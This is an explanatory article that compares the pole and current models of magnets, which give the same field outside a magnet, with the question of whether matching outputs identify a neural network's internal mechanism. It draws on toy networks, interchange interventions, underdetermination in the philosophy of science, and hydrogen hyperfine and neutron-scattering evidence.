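# Equivalent source descriptions of magnets, and whether matching external behaviour can pin down a neural network's internal mechanism

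## The question, and the ideas it needs

In the physics of magnets, equivalent sources are different arrangements of magnetic charge or electric current that produce the same magnetic field throughout a stated region. The standard example is the region outside a bar magnet. Suppose a physicist can measure the field anywhere outside the magnet but not inside it. However finely she maps the field, two descriptions of the interior will fit her measurements, one based on magnetic charge and the other on electric current.

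In the pole model, or Gilbert model, positive magnetic charge covers one end of the magnet and negative magnetic charge covers the other. These charges produce the magnetic field much as a pair of charged plates produces an electric field. In the current model, or Ampèrian model, the field comes from electric currents that run around the sides of the magnet, as in a coil of wire, and there is no magnetic charge. The two models give the same field at every point outside the magnet, but inside it their fields differ, even in direction.

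People who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. They can easily collect a network's outputs, but they want to know how the network produces them. The outputs may not determine this, just as the field outside a magnet does not determine what is inside it.

### Networks and mechanisms

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps. Its inputs are numbers, which in a language model stand for pieces of text. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers that reach it by fixed factors, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, often "replace anything negative with zero". The result is the unit's activation for that input. Activations feed into further units, and the last units give the outputs. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them bit by bit until the outputs are good. This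 is why developers almost never understand the mechanisms inside the systems they train, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Two very small networks are enough to define the terms. Both take two numbers, a and b, and return their absolute difference, |a − b|.

- Network A has two hidden units (units between input and output), with activations h1 = max(0, a − b) and h2 = max(0, b − a). Its output is h1 + h2.
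- Network B has three, with activations h1 = max(0, a − b), h2 = max(0, a) and h3 = max(0, b). Its output is 2h1 − h2 + h3.

Given 5 and 3, both networks return 2. A network's behaviour is its outputs on a stated set of inputs, so whether two networks behave the same can depend on that set. A and B agree whenever a and b are both zero or more, but given −1 and 0, A returns 1 and B returns 0. A network's mechanism is the internal steps and parts that produce its behaviour. The mechanisms of A and B differ because A computes the excess of each number over the other and adds the two excesses, whereas B doubles one excess and then corrects for the doubling.

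A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. For example, the first hidden unit of network A and its connections are a circuit for the task restricted to cases where a is the larger number, because the other hidden unit outputs zero in those cases.

In an intervention, the experimenter sets an internal value and observes what changes. This gives evidence unavailable from observation alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If certain activations differ between refusals and compliant answers, an observer can predict refusal from them, but an earlier process in the network might cause both the activations and the refusal. To test whether the activations have any influence, an experimenter can change them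 and see whether the model still refuses.

In an interchange intervention the new value comes from the network itself. In the version that He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, use, the experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of some components with those that a second, "donor" input produces, and lets the computation continue. On the two small networks, with 5 and 3 as the input and 9 and 3 as the donor, the results are these:

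| Treatment of the first hidden unit | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone (activation 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Given its donor value, 6 | 6 | 10 |

In network A, the swap produces exactly the answer for the donor input. In B, it produces a number that is wrong for both inputs, because the other two units still hold 5 and 3. This one internal test distinguishes two networks that no comparison of outputs on positive inputs could tell apart.

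Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out such mechanisms in networks that nobody designed. Sharkey and colleagues describe the field's reverse-engineering branch as a cycle of breaking a network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The mechanisms they find can be strange. For example, a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a way of representing numbers as waves, where a person would carry.

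Researchers often call an explanation faithful, but the word is vague unless they say which test they mean. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. As an explanation of network A, network B would pass the behavioural test on positive inputs but fail the explanatory one.

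### What evidence can leave open

*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it is compatible with one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on. If the shopper bought at least one of each, four combinations are possible, so the number of oranges is unidentifiable from the total. Counting the fruit as well would identify it, since seven pieces, for example, can only be three oranges and four apples. The total alone does show that the number of apples is even, because it is even in all four combinations.

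A mechanism or an explanation is identifiable when it is the only one compatible with the stated evidence and assumptions. Joshi and colleagues use "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot distinguish. Evidence may identify the class without showing which member is correct, just as we can work out from the shopper's total that the number of apples is even, but not what the number is. The question "is the mechanism identifiable?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measurements are permitted and how precise an answer must be.

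Philosophers of science use the term contrastive underdetermination for cases where rival theories fit the same evidence. The problem may be temporary, if future evidence could distinguish the theories, or permanent, if no possible evidence could. Bas van Fraassen gave an example of the permanent kind in 1980. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so nobody inside it could find out which is true. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to P. Kyle Stanford, is that such rivals merely add an untestable claim to a theory that doesn't need it. In this example, the claim is about absolute velocity, and without it there are no longer two rival theories.

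The sealed magnet is different because both pictures make definite claims about its interior, which a physicist allowed to put a probe inside can test. This fits Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin's 1991 point that judgements of empirical equivalence hold only relative to the instruments available at the time. They also held that anyone who claims there is a rival theory should establish this case by case. That is easy to do for magnets, but for networks somebody has to produce the second mechanism or the second explanation, and it matters a good deal which of the two they produce.

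### Three questions that often run together

People arguing about whether behaviour determines mechanism tend to mix up three questions: whether two networks with the same behaviour share a mechanism, whether one network can be explained in several ways, and whether two differently worded explanations differ in substance.

Two networks can behave the same without sharing a mechanism, as A and B show, and researchers have built larger examples. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. A network can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or it can check for duplicates by counting, because ten numbers from that range with no repeats must include every one. Sun and Toneva wrote four sorting procedures and two counting procedures directly into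 the weights of transformers, the type of network behind language models, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They also scored how hard it is to tell two procedures apart by their networks' internal activations. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

The mechanisms in those networks were planted, but ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms for the same behaviour. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Every network reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network on which an interchange intervention succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Size is a fairly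 crude way to compare mechanisms, but these differences are enough to show that perfect accuracy did not determine the circuit.

The same paper describes a pair of networks that is a closer analogue of the sealed magnet. One contains feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but at a chosen delay their outputs follow the same probabilities for every input, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

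The 2025 paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* studies networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so a single image shows everything the network does. In one network that draws a skull, the symmetry of the face is visible in the internal activations. Conventional training on the same skull usually produces a network that draws the two halves through separate, entangled pathways. The two networks' images look alike, but small changes to the weights distort them differently.

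Whether one network has several explanations is a question about a single set of weights. Knowing all the weights does not answer it, because a list of multiplications is hardly an explanation. People want a shorter account, such as "it sorts the list", and more than one might fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but posit different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They found incompatible explanations of both kinds for a tiny network trained on a logic task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree on the general question, arguing that a network has one underlying explanation, which lies in its internal computations.

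For the sealed magnet, these two questions are hard to separate. If two different interiors would produce the same outside field, we cannot tell from that field which one this magnet has. A researcher who can reach a language model only through its text has the same problem. Once the weights are available, the existence of another network with the same outputs no longer leaves doubt about what this one computes, step by step, and any remaining doubt concerns the shorter account.

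### When different words describe the same thing

The comparison with magnets is this reference's own. The nearest published comparison appears to be Méloux and colleagues' comparison with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two formulations of the classical physics of moving bodies. It bears on whether explanations that are worded differently are actually different.

North, in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, works through the case of a pendulum. Let a weight of mass m hang on a rigid string of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical, with g the strength of gravity. The Lagrangian method describes the state by the angle and its rate of change, ω, and starts from kinetic energy minus potential energy:

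L = ½ml²ω² + mgl cos θ

Its general rule equates the rate of change of ∂L/∂ω with ∂L/∂θ, which here gives ml² dω/dt = −mgl sin θ. The Hamiltonian method describes the state by the angle and a momentum, p = ml²ω, and starts from the total energy:

H = p²/(2ml²) − mgl cos θ

Its two rules, one for each variable, give ω = p/(ml²) and dp/dt = −mgl sin θ. Either way, dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ, so the pendulum's motion is the same.

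Most physicists regard the two formulations as one theory in different notations. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, reports that North and Erik Curiel disagree, North because the formulations have different underlying mathematical structures. Barrett finds that test too strict because it would also split general relativity into two theories, one for each of two sign conventions used in textbooks. He prefers to ask whether one can translate every model of one theory into the other and back without losing structure or empirical content. By that standard the majority view is defensible, though someone who understands the two formulations in a certain way can still side with North and Curiel. The answer depends on the meaning of "equivalent", which textbooks seldom define.

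The same difficulty arises with networks. Suppose we double the weights coming into the first hidden unit of network A and halve the weight going out. On inputs 5 and 3, the unit's activation rises from 2 to 4, but the output is still 2. Such a change, which leaves the output the same on every input, is called a symmetry. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) treats this rescaling as what physicists call gauge redundancy, meaning that the description changes but the thing described does not. That seems right for the outputs but less clearly right for the network's internals, since *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) finds that networks with identical outputs can differ in their sensitivity to noise. In network A, an error of 1 in the first unit's activation shifts the output by 1 before the rescaling and by only a half after it.

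Sun and Toneva propose treating two explanations of networks as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this rule, sorting in ascending order and sorting in descending order are different explanations if some network does only one of them, although a reader who only wants to know whether the network sorts may not care about the difference.

No experiment on a pendulum can distinguish Hamiltonian from Lagrangian mechanics, but the pole and current descriptions of a magnet make different predictions about its interior. This report uses magnets because they show underdetermination that depends on where one is allowed to measure. Joshi and colleagues also use a magnetic example, in which two iron filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a nearby magnet. One filing is magnetised and the other is not, so the example shows what a new kind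 of test can reveal but does not involve rival accounts of one magnet.

Researchers take roughly three positions on whether evidence can single out one explanation of how a neural network works. Some hold that no number of matching outputs can reveal the mechanism. Others hold that enough access to the network determines it, because an experimenter can read every weight and set any activation. The pragmatic view is that nobody needs a single true explanation as long as the one they have serves its purpose.

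## How poles and currents give a magnet the same outside field

The magnetisation of a material, M, is its magnetic moment per unit volume. A magnetic moment describes a small magnet's strength and its direction, from south pole to north pole. In the current model, the small magnet is a loop of current I around an area A, with moment IA. In the pole model, it is a pair of magnetic charges, P and −P, separated by a distance ℓ, with moment Pℓ. André-Marie Ampère showed in the 1820s that a tiny loop and a tiny pair exert the same forces on other magnets whenever IA = Pℓ, as Chaib and Assis explain in *Ampère's Electrodynamics*. For example, one ampere around a square centimetre is equivalent to charges of ±0.01 ampere-metres placed a centimetre apart, except close to the source.

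Physicists use two magnetic fields, B, measured in teslas, and H, measured like M in amperes per metre. The relation between them is

B = μ0(H + M)

where μ0 is a constant, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ tesla-metres per ampere. Where there is no magnetised matter, M is zero and B is simply μ0H. Inside a magnet the two fields differ, and each model has its own use for them. In the pole model, magnetic charges produce H, and μ0H is the field that would act on a probe. In the current model, currents produce B, and B would act on the probe. The leftover field in each model is only a mathematical convenience, as Schulte Westhoff (2024), in *Classical Models of the Electron Spin*, points out. To compare the models we therefore have to compare μ0H, calculated from charges, with B, calculated from currents.

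### Charge on the ends, current around the sides

Suppose a bar magnet consists of many tiny magnets that all point along its length. If each one is a pair of poles, every north pole inside the bar sits next to a neighbour's south pole, and the two cancel. Only the poles at the ends of the bar are left over. If each tiny magnet is a current loop, the loops lie side by side across the bar. Where two loops meet, their currents run in opposite directions and cancel. The outermost loops have no neighbour on one side, so a leftover current runs around the sides of the bar.

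If the magnetisation varies from place to place, some charge or current also remains in the interior. Where M weakens along its own direction, the north poles of the stronger region outweigh the south poles of the weaker region beside it. Where M weakens across its own direction, neighbouring loops carry unequal currents, and a net current flows between them. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Magnetostatics* derives the volume current by adding up these differences. The general formulas are:

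| | Pole model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Density inside the material | charge −∇·M | current ∇×M |
| Density on the surface | charge M·n | current M×n |

The divergence, ∇·M, is positive where more of M leaves a small region than enters it. The curl, ∇×M, measures how strongly M circulates around a point. The arrow n has length 1 and points straight out of the surface, so M·n is the part of M that points outwards. M×n is as large as the part of M that lies along the surface, but points at right angles to that part.

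A strong neodymium bar magnet might be 5 cm long, with square ends of 1 cm² and a uniform magnetisation of 1,000,000 A/m. Because the magnetisation is uniform, neither model places any charge or current inside it. In the pole model, the ends have charges of +100 and −100 ampere-metres. In the current model, 1,000,000 amperes flow around the sides per metre of length, which totals 50,000 amperes for the whole bar. Both models give a magnetic moment of 5 A·m², calculated as charge times length (100 × 0.05) in the pole model and current times end area (50,000 × 0.0001) in the current model.

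Nobody has found an isolated magnetic charge, and LibreTexts' *A Second Approach to Magnetostatics* treats −∇·M as a definition that makes calculation easier. It lets students reuse the solutions they have learned for electric charges. We still need a proof that this gives the right answer near the magnet, because the field there depends on the details of the magnet's shape, and equal moments are not enough to establish it.

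### The equivalence proof

Take a magnet whose magnetisation does not change with time, and suppose there are no current-carrying wires nearby. In the pole model, H obeys the equations that govern the electric field of stationary charges:

∇·H = −∇·M

∇×H = 0

In words, H begins and ends on the magnetic charges and does not circulate. Solve these equations for the H that fades to zero far from the magnet, and then use it to form a new field, B = μ0(H + M). Its divergence is

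∇·B = μ0(∇·H + ∇·M) = μ0(−∇·M + ∇·M) = 0

and its curl is

∇×B = μ0(∇×H + ∇×M) = μ0∇×M

The field of any steady current has zero divergence and a curl equal to μ0 times the current density. The new field therefore satisfies the equations of the current model, in which the current density is ∇×M.

It remains to check that no other field satisfies them. If there were two such fields, their difference would have neither divergence nor curl anywhere. Each component of the difference would then satisfy Laplace's equation, whose solutions have no peaks or troughs. A quantity that has no peaks or troughs and fades to zero in every direction must be zero everywhere, so the two fields would be identical. Hence the B that we built from magnetic charges is the field of the current model, and the two models differ by

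B − μ0H = μ0M

Outside the magnet M is zero, so the fields agree exactly, right up to the surface. Inside they differ by μ0M.

At the surface of a real magnet, M drops abruptly to zero, so its divergence and curl are infinite there. We can replace the surface with a thin skin in which M falls smoothly. The charge −∇·M in the skin adds up to M·n per unit area, and the current ∇×M adds up to M×n per unit width. These totals stay the same as the skin gets thinner, which gives the surface formulas in the table.

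Schulte Westhoff argues in the opposite direction, from currents to charges, and allows the magnetisation to change with time. The pole model then needs a magnetic current, ∂M/∂t, as well as magnetic charge, but the two models still give the same fields outside the magnet.

Earlier papers disagreed about whether the total force on a magnet is the same in the pole and current models. Schulte Westhoff finds that the magnet's acceleration and rotation are the same in both unless an outside source, such as an electric current, lies within the magnetised region. Without such a source, watching how the magnet moves in a known field can't tell the models apart, because its acceleration and rotation can be calculated from the fields on a surface drawn around it, where the models agree.

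The result also holds when the magnet shrinks to a point. Mohr (2026), in *Magnetic moments in the Poynting theorem, Maxwell equations, Dirac equation, and QED*, compares a current loop and a pair of opposite magnetic charges as models of the electron. He calls neither model realistic, but in classical physics their fields are equal everywhere except at the electron's location.

### A magnetised sphere, worked both ways

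A uniformly magnetised sphere is the easiest case to solve completely. Let the sphere have radius a and magnetisation M pointing up, and let θ be the angle from the upward direction. The derivation in the University of Texas' *Uniformly Magnetized Sphere* starts from the surface charge, M cos θ, which is positive on the upper half and negative on the lower half. It looks for a potential φ, a single number at each point, whose downhill slope is H. The solution is

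φ = (M/3) r cos θ inside the sphere

φ = (Ma³/3) cos θ / r² outside it

where r is the distance from the centre. Both expressions equal (Ma/3) cos θ at the surface, as they should. The slope of φ in the outward direction is (M/3) cos θ just inside and −(2M/3) cos θ just outside. It therefore drops by M cos θ, which is exactly the surface charge. Taking the downhill slope gives a uniform interior field, H = −M/3. Outside, the field is that of a dipole, the idealised tiny magnet, with moment

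m = (4/3)πa³M

Goshen College's *The field of a magnetized body* shows that the surface current in the current model is M sin θ, strongest at the equator and zero at the top and bottom. Lecture notes from Michigan State University solve for the field of this current without using charges, and obtain the same dipole field outside and a uniform field B = (2/3)μ0M inside.

With M = 1,000,000 A/m, μ0M is about 1.26 T. The current model gives an interior field of +0.84 T, along the magnetisation, and the pole model gives −0.42 T, against it. A coil's field runs straight through the coil, whereas the field between two charged surfaces runs from the positive surface to the negative one, which is downwards here. The two interior fields differ by 1.26 T, which equals μ0M, in agreement with the proof.

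Measurements outside the sphere do not favour either model, even close to the surface. The field just above the top of the sphere is +0.84 T, the same as the interior field in the current model. The field just outside the equator is −0.42 T, the same as the interior field in the pole model. In each model the field is continuous across one part of the surface and jumps at another, but a physicist who can measure only outside the sphere cannot tell where the jumps are.

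The interior fields depend on the magnet's shape, but their difference does not. LibreTexts works two extreme cases, a very long rod magnetised along its length and a very wide, thin disc magnetised through its thickness. For the same M the interior fields, in teslas, are:

| Shape | Pole model, μ0H | Current model, B |
|---|---|---|
| Very long rod | 0 | +1.26 |
| Sphere | −0.42 | +0.84 |
| Very wide, thin disc | −1.26 | 0 |

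The rod's charges are too far away to matter, as is the current around the disc's rim. For both shapes, LibreTexts also calculates B from the currents and gets the same result as from the charges.

### Interiors with different magnetisation

So far the two models have had the same magnetisation and have differed only in whether poles or currents produce the field. A physicist outside the magnet usually does not know the magnetisation either, and many different magnetisations fit her measurements.

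The sphere's outside field depends on its radius a and magnetisation M only through the moment m, which is proportional to a³M, so the field determines the moment but not the size. For example, if the sphere has a radius of 1 cm and the usual magnetisation of 1,000,000 A/m, a sphere with half the radius and eight times the magnetisation, centred on the same point, has the same moment and produces the same field everywhere outside the larger one. The smaller sphere could not be made of iron, whose magnetisation cannot exceed about 1.7 million A/m. But an iron sphere of radius 9 mm would need only 1.37 million A/m to have the same moment, which is within that limit.

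An ideal ring magnetised around its circumference has no outside field. Each tiny magnet's north pole touches the next one's south pole, so no magnetic charge is left over and H is zero inside and outside the ring. B is therefore μ0M in the material and zero everywhere else. The University of Illinois' *Poles on Toroidal Magnets?* (2007) originally stated that the outside field merely falls off faster than usual, and a follow-up answer in 2015 corrected this to zero in the ideal case. An ideal coil wound around a ring-shaped core also has no outside field, which MIT course notes derive from Ampère's law. A ring magnet of this kind, at any strength, could be added to any proposed interior with room for it and would be undetectable from outside.

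A hollow ball magnetised radially outwards is the reverse of the ring, which has currents but no charges. The ball's magnetisation has no curl and no component along the surface, so the current model has no currents and gives no field anywhere. The pole model has positive charge on the outer surface and negative charge further in. The total charge is zero and the arrangement is spherically symmetric, so the charges produce no field outside the ball.

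Baratchart, Gerhards and colleagues (2021) characterise all such cases in *Unique reconstruction of simple magnetizations from their magnetic potential*. Any magnetisation is a sum of three parts. The first has lines that never begin or end and do not cross the surface, like the ring's. The second is the gradient of a function that is zero on the surface, as in the radially magnetised ball. The third is the gradient of a function that satisfies Laplace's equation inside the material, and the simplest example is a uniform magnetisation. Only the third part can produce a field outside.

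If two magnetisations have the same outside field, subtracting one from the other leaves an invisible magnetisation, meaning one with no outside field. Invisible magnetisations therefore account for all of the ambiguity, and *Decomposition of L²-vector fields on Lipschitz surfaces* (2020) attributes the lack of a unique answer to them. For the two spheres, the invisible magnetisation is the small sphere combined with a reversed copy of the large one.

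### From Poisson's fluids to Gauss's surface layer

The two models began as rival theories of what a magnet is. Ampère proposed the current theory in 1820, within months of Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery that a current-carrying wire deflects a compass needle. He regarded a magnet as "an assembly of electric currents in planes perpendicular to its axis" (translation by Chaib and Assis). He pictured large loops around the whole magnet, but his friend Augustin-Jean Fresnel suggested that the currents circled each particle of the metal.

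In January 1821 Ampère left open whether the currents in a magnet were large loops around its axis or molecular currents, because the large loops explained every known phenomenon equally well. Fresnel argued against the large loops on grounds that did not depend on the outside field. If the currents ran around the axis, cutting a hollow steel magnet lengthwise would destroy its magnetism, but it does not. Large currents should also warm the steel, but magnets are no warmer than their surroundings. Ampère came to prefer the molecular currents, though in a letter of 1833 he still left open whether they exist in a metal before it is magnetised.

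Siméon-Denis Poisson presented the most developed pole theory to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1824. He assumed two magnetic fluids, austral and boreal, which correspond to north and south magnetic charge, and calculated the force from a thin sheet with one fluid on each face. The following year Ampère replaced the sheet with a current around its edge and obtained formulas that differed only by a constant factor. He also proved that the shape of the sheet makes no difference as long as the edge is the same. For example, a flat disc and a dome with the same rim produce the same field everywhere except within the sheets.

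This equivalence could not show that Ampère was right, because poles and currents give the same outside field. He argued for currents because they made the theory simpler. If magnets are made of currents, one law covers the forces between two magnets, between a magnet and a wire, and between two wires, and the magnetic fluids are unnecessary. Many of his contemporaries were unconvinced. Chaib and Assis list Ørsted, Jean-Baptiste Biot, Félix Savart and Michael Faraday among his critics.

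George Green's 1828 *Essay on the Application of Mathematical Analysis to the Theories of Electricity and Magnetism* gave the mathematics for a much broader kind of substitution. For any closed surface around a set of charges, a suitable layer of charge on that surface alone produces the same field outside it as the charges within. For example, suppose a metal shell encloses some charges and is connected to the ground. Charge flows onto the shell until the field outside is zero, so the shell's charge cancels the outside field of the charges within. Reversing the sign of the shell's charge and removing the original charges therefore gives the same outside field that the original charges produced without the shell.

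Carl Friedrich Gauss applied the idea to the Earth in his *General Theory of Terrestrial Magnetism* of 1839. He stated that a layer of magnetic fluid on the surface could replace any distribution of fluids below it without changing the field anywhere above, and he published a general proof in 1840. Gauss also showed that measurements over the whole surface can still separate the part of the field that comes from sources below from the part that comes from sources above.

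In modern terms, every possible potential on a closed surface corresponds to exactly one layer of charge on that surface. Baratchart and colleagues use a form of this result that also covers surfaces with corners and edges. The layer is unique only for a given surface. The 1 cm sphere's actual surface charge, for example, has a peak density of 1,000,000 A/m. It can be replaced by a layer of the same pattern on an imaginary sphere of radius 2 cm, in the empty space around the magnet, with a peak density of 125,000 A/m. Beyond 2 cm from the centre, the two layers produce identical fields.

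### How geophysicists narrow the choice

Geophysicists face this ambiguity whenever they infer the magnetisation of buried rock from the field above it. Baratchart and colleagues prove that the Earth's magnetic field alone does not determine the thickness of the magnetised layer in the lithosphere, the planet's rigid outer shell. To estimate the thickness, geophysicists have to assume something else about the rock.

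The usual assumptions depend on the purpose. For large-scale maps, researchers often place all the magnetisation on the Earth's surface, much as Gauss did. To estimate the thickness of the magnetised layer, they often assume that it is the same everywhere and that the pattern of magnetisation is statistically similar at different scales. For rock samples, they may assume that each magnetic grain is uniformly magnetised. Baratchart and colleagues caution that such assumptions may not be enough to give a unique answer. *On the Unique Reconstruction of Induced Spherical Magnetizations* (2015) shows that, for magnetisation on a sphere, several answers can remain even when the field that magnetised the rock is known and only the rock's susceptibility, or how readily it becomes magnetised, is unknown.

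Other assumptions do narrow or remove the ambiguity. Baratchart and colleagues show that if separate grains together produce no outside field, then each grain produces none by itself, so grains that do produce outside fields cannot completely cancel one another. Their main result is that the outside field completely determines a magnetisation made up of a finite number of uniformly magnetised rectangular blocks, even if the number, sizes and positions of the blocks are unknown. The hidden ring does not contradict this, because rectangular blocks cannot reproduce it exactly. Four bar magnets laid in a square come close, but the charge left over at the corners produces some outside field.

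This guarantee is fragile in practice because the blocks can be arbitrarily small, so they can approximate any magnetisation, including the 1 cm sphere and its 9 mm counterpart. The two block-built spheres have different outside fields, but the difference shrinks as the blocks get smaller and eventually drops below the noise of any instrument. Baratchart and colleagues find that the possible error in the reconstruction grows exponentially as the blocks get smaller. A survey can therefore recover a few large blocks far more reliably than many small ones, and its data cannot show whether the rock is made of blocks.

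## Measurements inside matter that separate poles from currents

A probe can distinguish the pole model from the current model only if it occupies the same place as the magnetised matter. Lowering a probe into a hole drilled in the magnet is not enough, because the hole contains no magnetised matter and both models predict the same reading there. Subatomic particles, unlike a compass, can occupy the same place as the matter. An electron spends a little of its time inside the nucleus of its atom, and a neutron, which has no electric charge, passes through solid iron.

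### The field at the centre of a point dipole

Take the uniformly magnetised sphere and shrink it, raising M so that the moment m, and with it the outside field, stays the same. The inside field grows as the volume V falls, because M = m/V, but the product of the inside field and the volume stays fixed:

current model: (2/3)μ0M × V = (2/3)μ0m

pole model: −(1/3)μ0M × V = −(1/3)μ0m

The radius appears in neither result, so both remain when the sphere shrinks to a point. Physicists write what is left as a contact term proportional to m δ(r), where the delta function δ(r) is zero everywhere except at the centre but adds up to 1 over any volume that includes it. The contact term is +(2/3)μ0m δ(r) for a current loop and −(1/3)μ0m δ(r) for a pair of poles, and the rest of the field is the same for both. According to *Quadrupolar contact terms and Hyperfine Structure*, Enrico Fermi found the term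 first and Hendrik Casimir found it independently.

If you add up the field over a ball large enough to hold the whole magnet, the totals are 2/3 and −1/3 of μ0m for every shape. A rod or a disc has a different interior field from a sphere, but the field just outside it is not a pure dipole field, and including that field gives the same totals.

### The 21-centimetre line

A hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron, each with spin (a built-in angular momentum) and an associated magnetic moment. Quantum mechanics describes the electron's position as a probability cloud. In the ground state, the state of lowest energy, the cloud is spherical and densest at the proton, where its density, |ψ(0)|², is about 2.15 × 10³⁰ per cubic metre.

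The energy of a magnetic moment in a field is −m·B, or −μ0m·H if the moment consists of literal poles. To find the electron's energy in the proton's field, we average over the cloud. The ordinary dipole field has a component along the proton's moment proportional to 3cos²θ − 1, which is +2 directly above or below the proton and −1 around the equator. The average of cos²θ over a sphere is exactly 1/3, so this part cancels on every spherical shell. Course notes from Ohio State University and the University of Texas both use this cancellation. Only the contact term is left:

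current model: E = −(2/3)μ0|ψ(0)|² mₑ·mₚ

pole model: E = +(1/3)μ0|ψ(0)|² mₑ·mₚ

The electron is inside the proton for only about five parts in 10¹⁵ of the time. But if the proton were a uniformly magnetised sphere of its measured size, B inside it would be about 5 trillion teslas, and that field multiplied by the fraction of time is large enough to measure.

The two spins can combine to give a total spin of 1 or 0. Because the electron's charge is negative, its moment points against its spin, whereas the proton's moment points along its spin. Writing μₑ and μₚ for the sizes of the moments, mₑ·mₚ is −μₑμₚ when the total spin is 1 and +3μₑμₚ when it is 0. (The 3 is a quantum effect. Two classical arrows of fixed length would give +1.) Dividing the energies by Planck's constant turns them into frequencies, in megahertz:

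| | Current model | Pole model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy with total spin 1 | +356 | −178 | |
| Energy with total spin 0 | −1,067 | +534 | |
| Gap between them | 1,423 | 711 | 1,420.4 |
| Lower state | spin 0 | spin 1 | spin 0 |
| Wavelength of the radio line | 21 cm | 42 cm | 21 cm |

The measured values come from experiments with beams of atoms. Nature's *The hydrogen 21 cm line* reproduces a 1951 report that gives the gap as 1,420.405 MHz, with the spin-1 state higher in energy. The electric-current model predicts 1,423 MHz if the proton is treated as fixed, and 1,420.5 MHz once its small motion is included. The calculation has no adjustable values because physicists measure both moments separately, from how the particles respond to an applied field. The pole model gets the size of the gap wrong by a factor of two and puts the states in the wrong order.

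John David Jackson made this argument in *The nature of intrinsic magnetic dipole moments* (1977), a report for CERN, the European physics laboratory, where he examined what we can learn about magnetic dipoles from the 21 cm line. In *Electric and Magnetic Dipoles in the Lorentz and Einstein-Laub Formulations*, Mansuripur (2015) summarises the question as whether the energy of one particle inside another depends on B or on H, and says the spectra clearly favour B. Griffiths (1982), in *Hyperfine splitting in the ground state of hydrogen*, presented the splitting to physics teachers through a calculation with two classical dipoles, similar to the one here.

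Jackson also considered atoms in which another particle replaces the proton. In muonium, that particle is a positive muon, a heavier relative of the electron's antiparticle. Muonium is a useful check because nobody has found any parts inside a muon. The proton is made of smaller moving charged particles, so a current inside it would be unsurprising. The muon's moment is 3.18 times the proton's, and the current model, corrected for the muon's motion, predicts a gap of about 4,464 MHz, compared with a measured gap of 4,463 MHz.

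### Neutrons in magnetised iron

A neutron has a magnetic moment despite having no charge. In 1936 Felix Bloch predicted that iron would scatter slow neutrons magnetically, producing polarised beams, in which the neutrons' moments mostly point the same way. Experimenters at Columbia University confirmed this the next year, according to the biographical entry *Felix Bloch*. Bloch's formula treated the particles as dipoles made of opposite magnetic poles. In 1937 Julian Schwinger derived a different formula from the electric current that Paul Dirac's theory assigns to the electron.

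The formulas differ because a neutron can overlap with an electron. *A Tutorial on the Classical Theories of Electromagnetic Scattering and Diffraction* (2020) calculates the neutron's potential energy at each point by averaging its magnetic energy with the electron over all the places where the electron might be. This average includes the contact term, and the way it varies through space determines the strength of the scattering.

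Neutron reflection from a crystal makes the difference easy to observe. The neutrons reflect from a stack of parallel atomic planes, and the magnetisation M rises at each plane and falls between planes. If M points perpendicular to the planes, it varies along its own direction, which produces alternating layers of magnetic charge in the pole model and no current in the current model. If M lies within the planes, it varies across its own direction, which produces currents but no charge. For a magnetisation at an angle α to the perpendicular, the magnetic part of the reflection is proportional to cos²α for poles and sin²α for currents. Each model predicts zero magnetic reflection at the angle where the other predicts the maximum, so an experimenter can distinguish them by turning the magnetisation.

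In 1951, Clifford Shull, Ernest Wollan and their colleagues measured magnetic reflections of neutrons from iron and from magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide. The magnetic reflection was strongest when the magnetisation lay in the reflecting crystal planes and vanished when it was perpendicular to them, as Schwinger's formula requires. One magnetite reflection changed so much with the direction of magnetisation that they suggested using it as a fast shutter for neutron beams.

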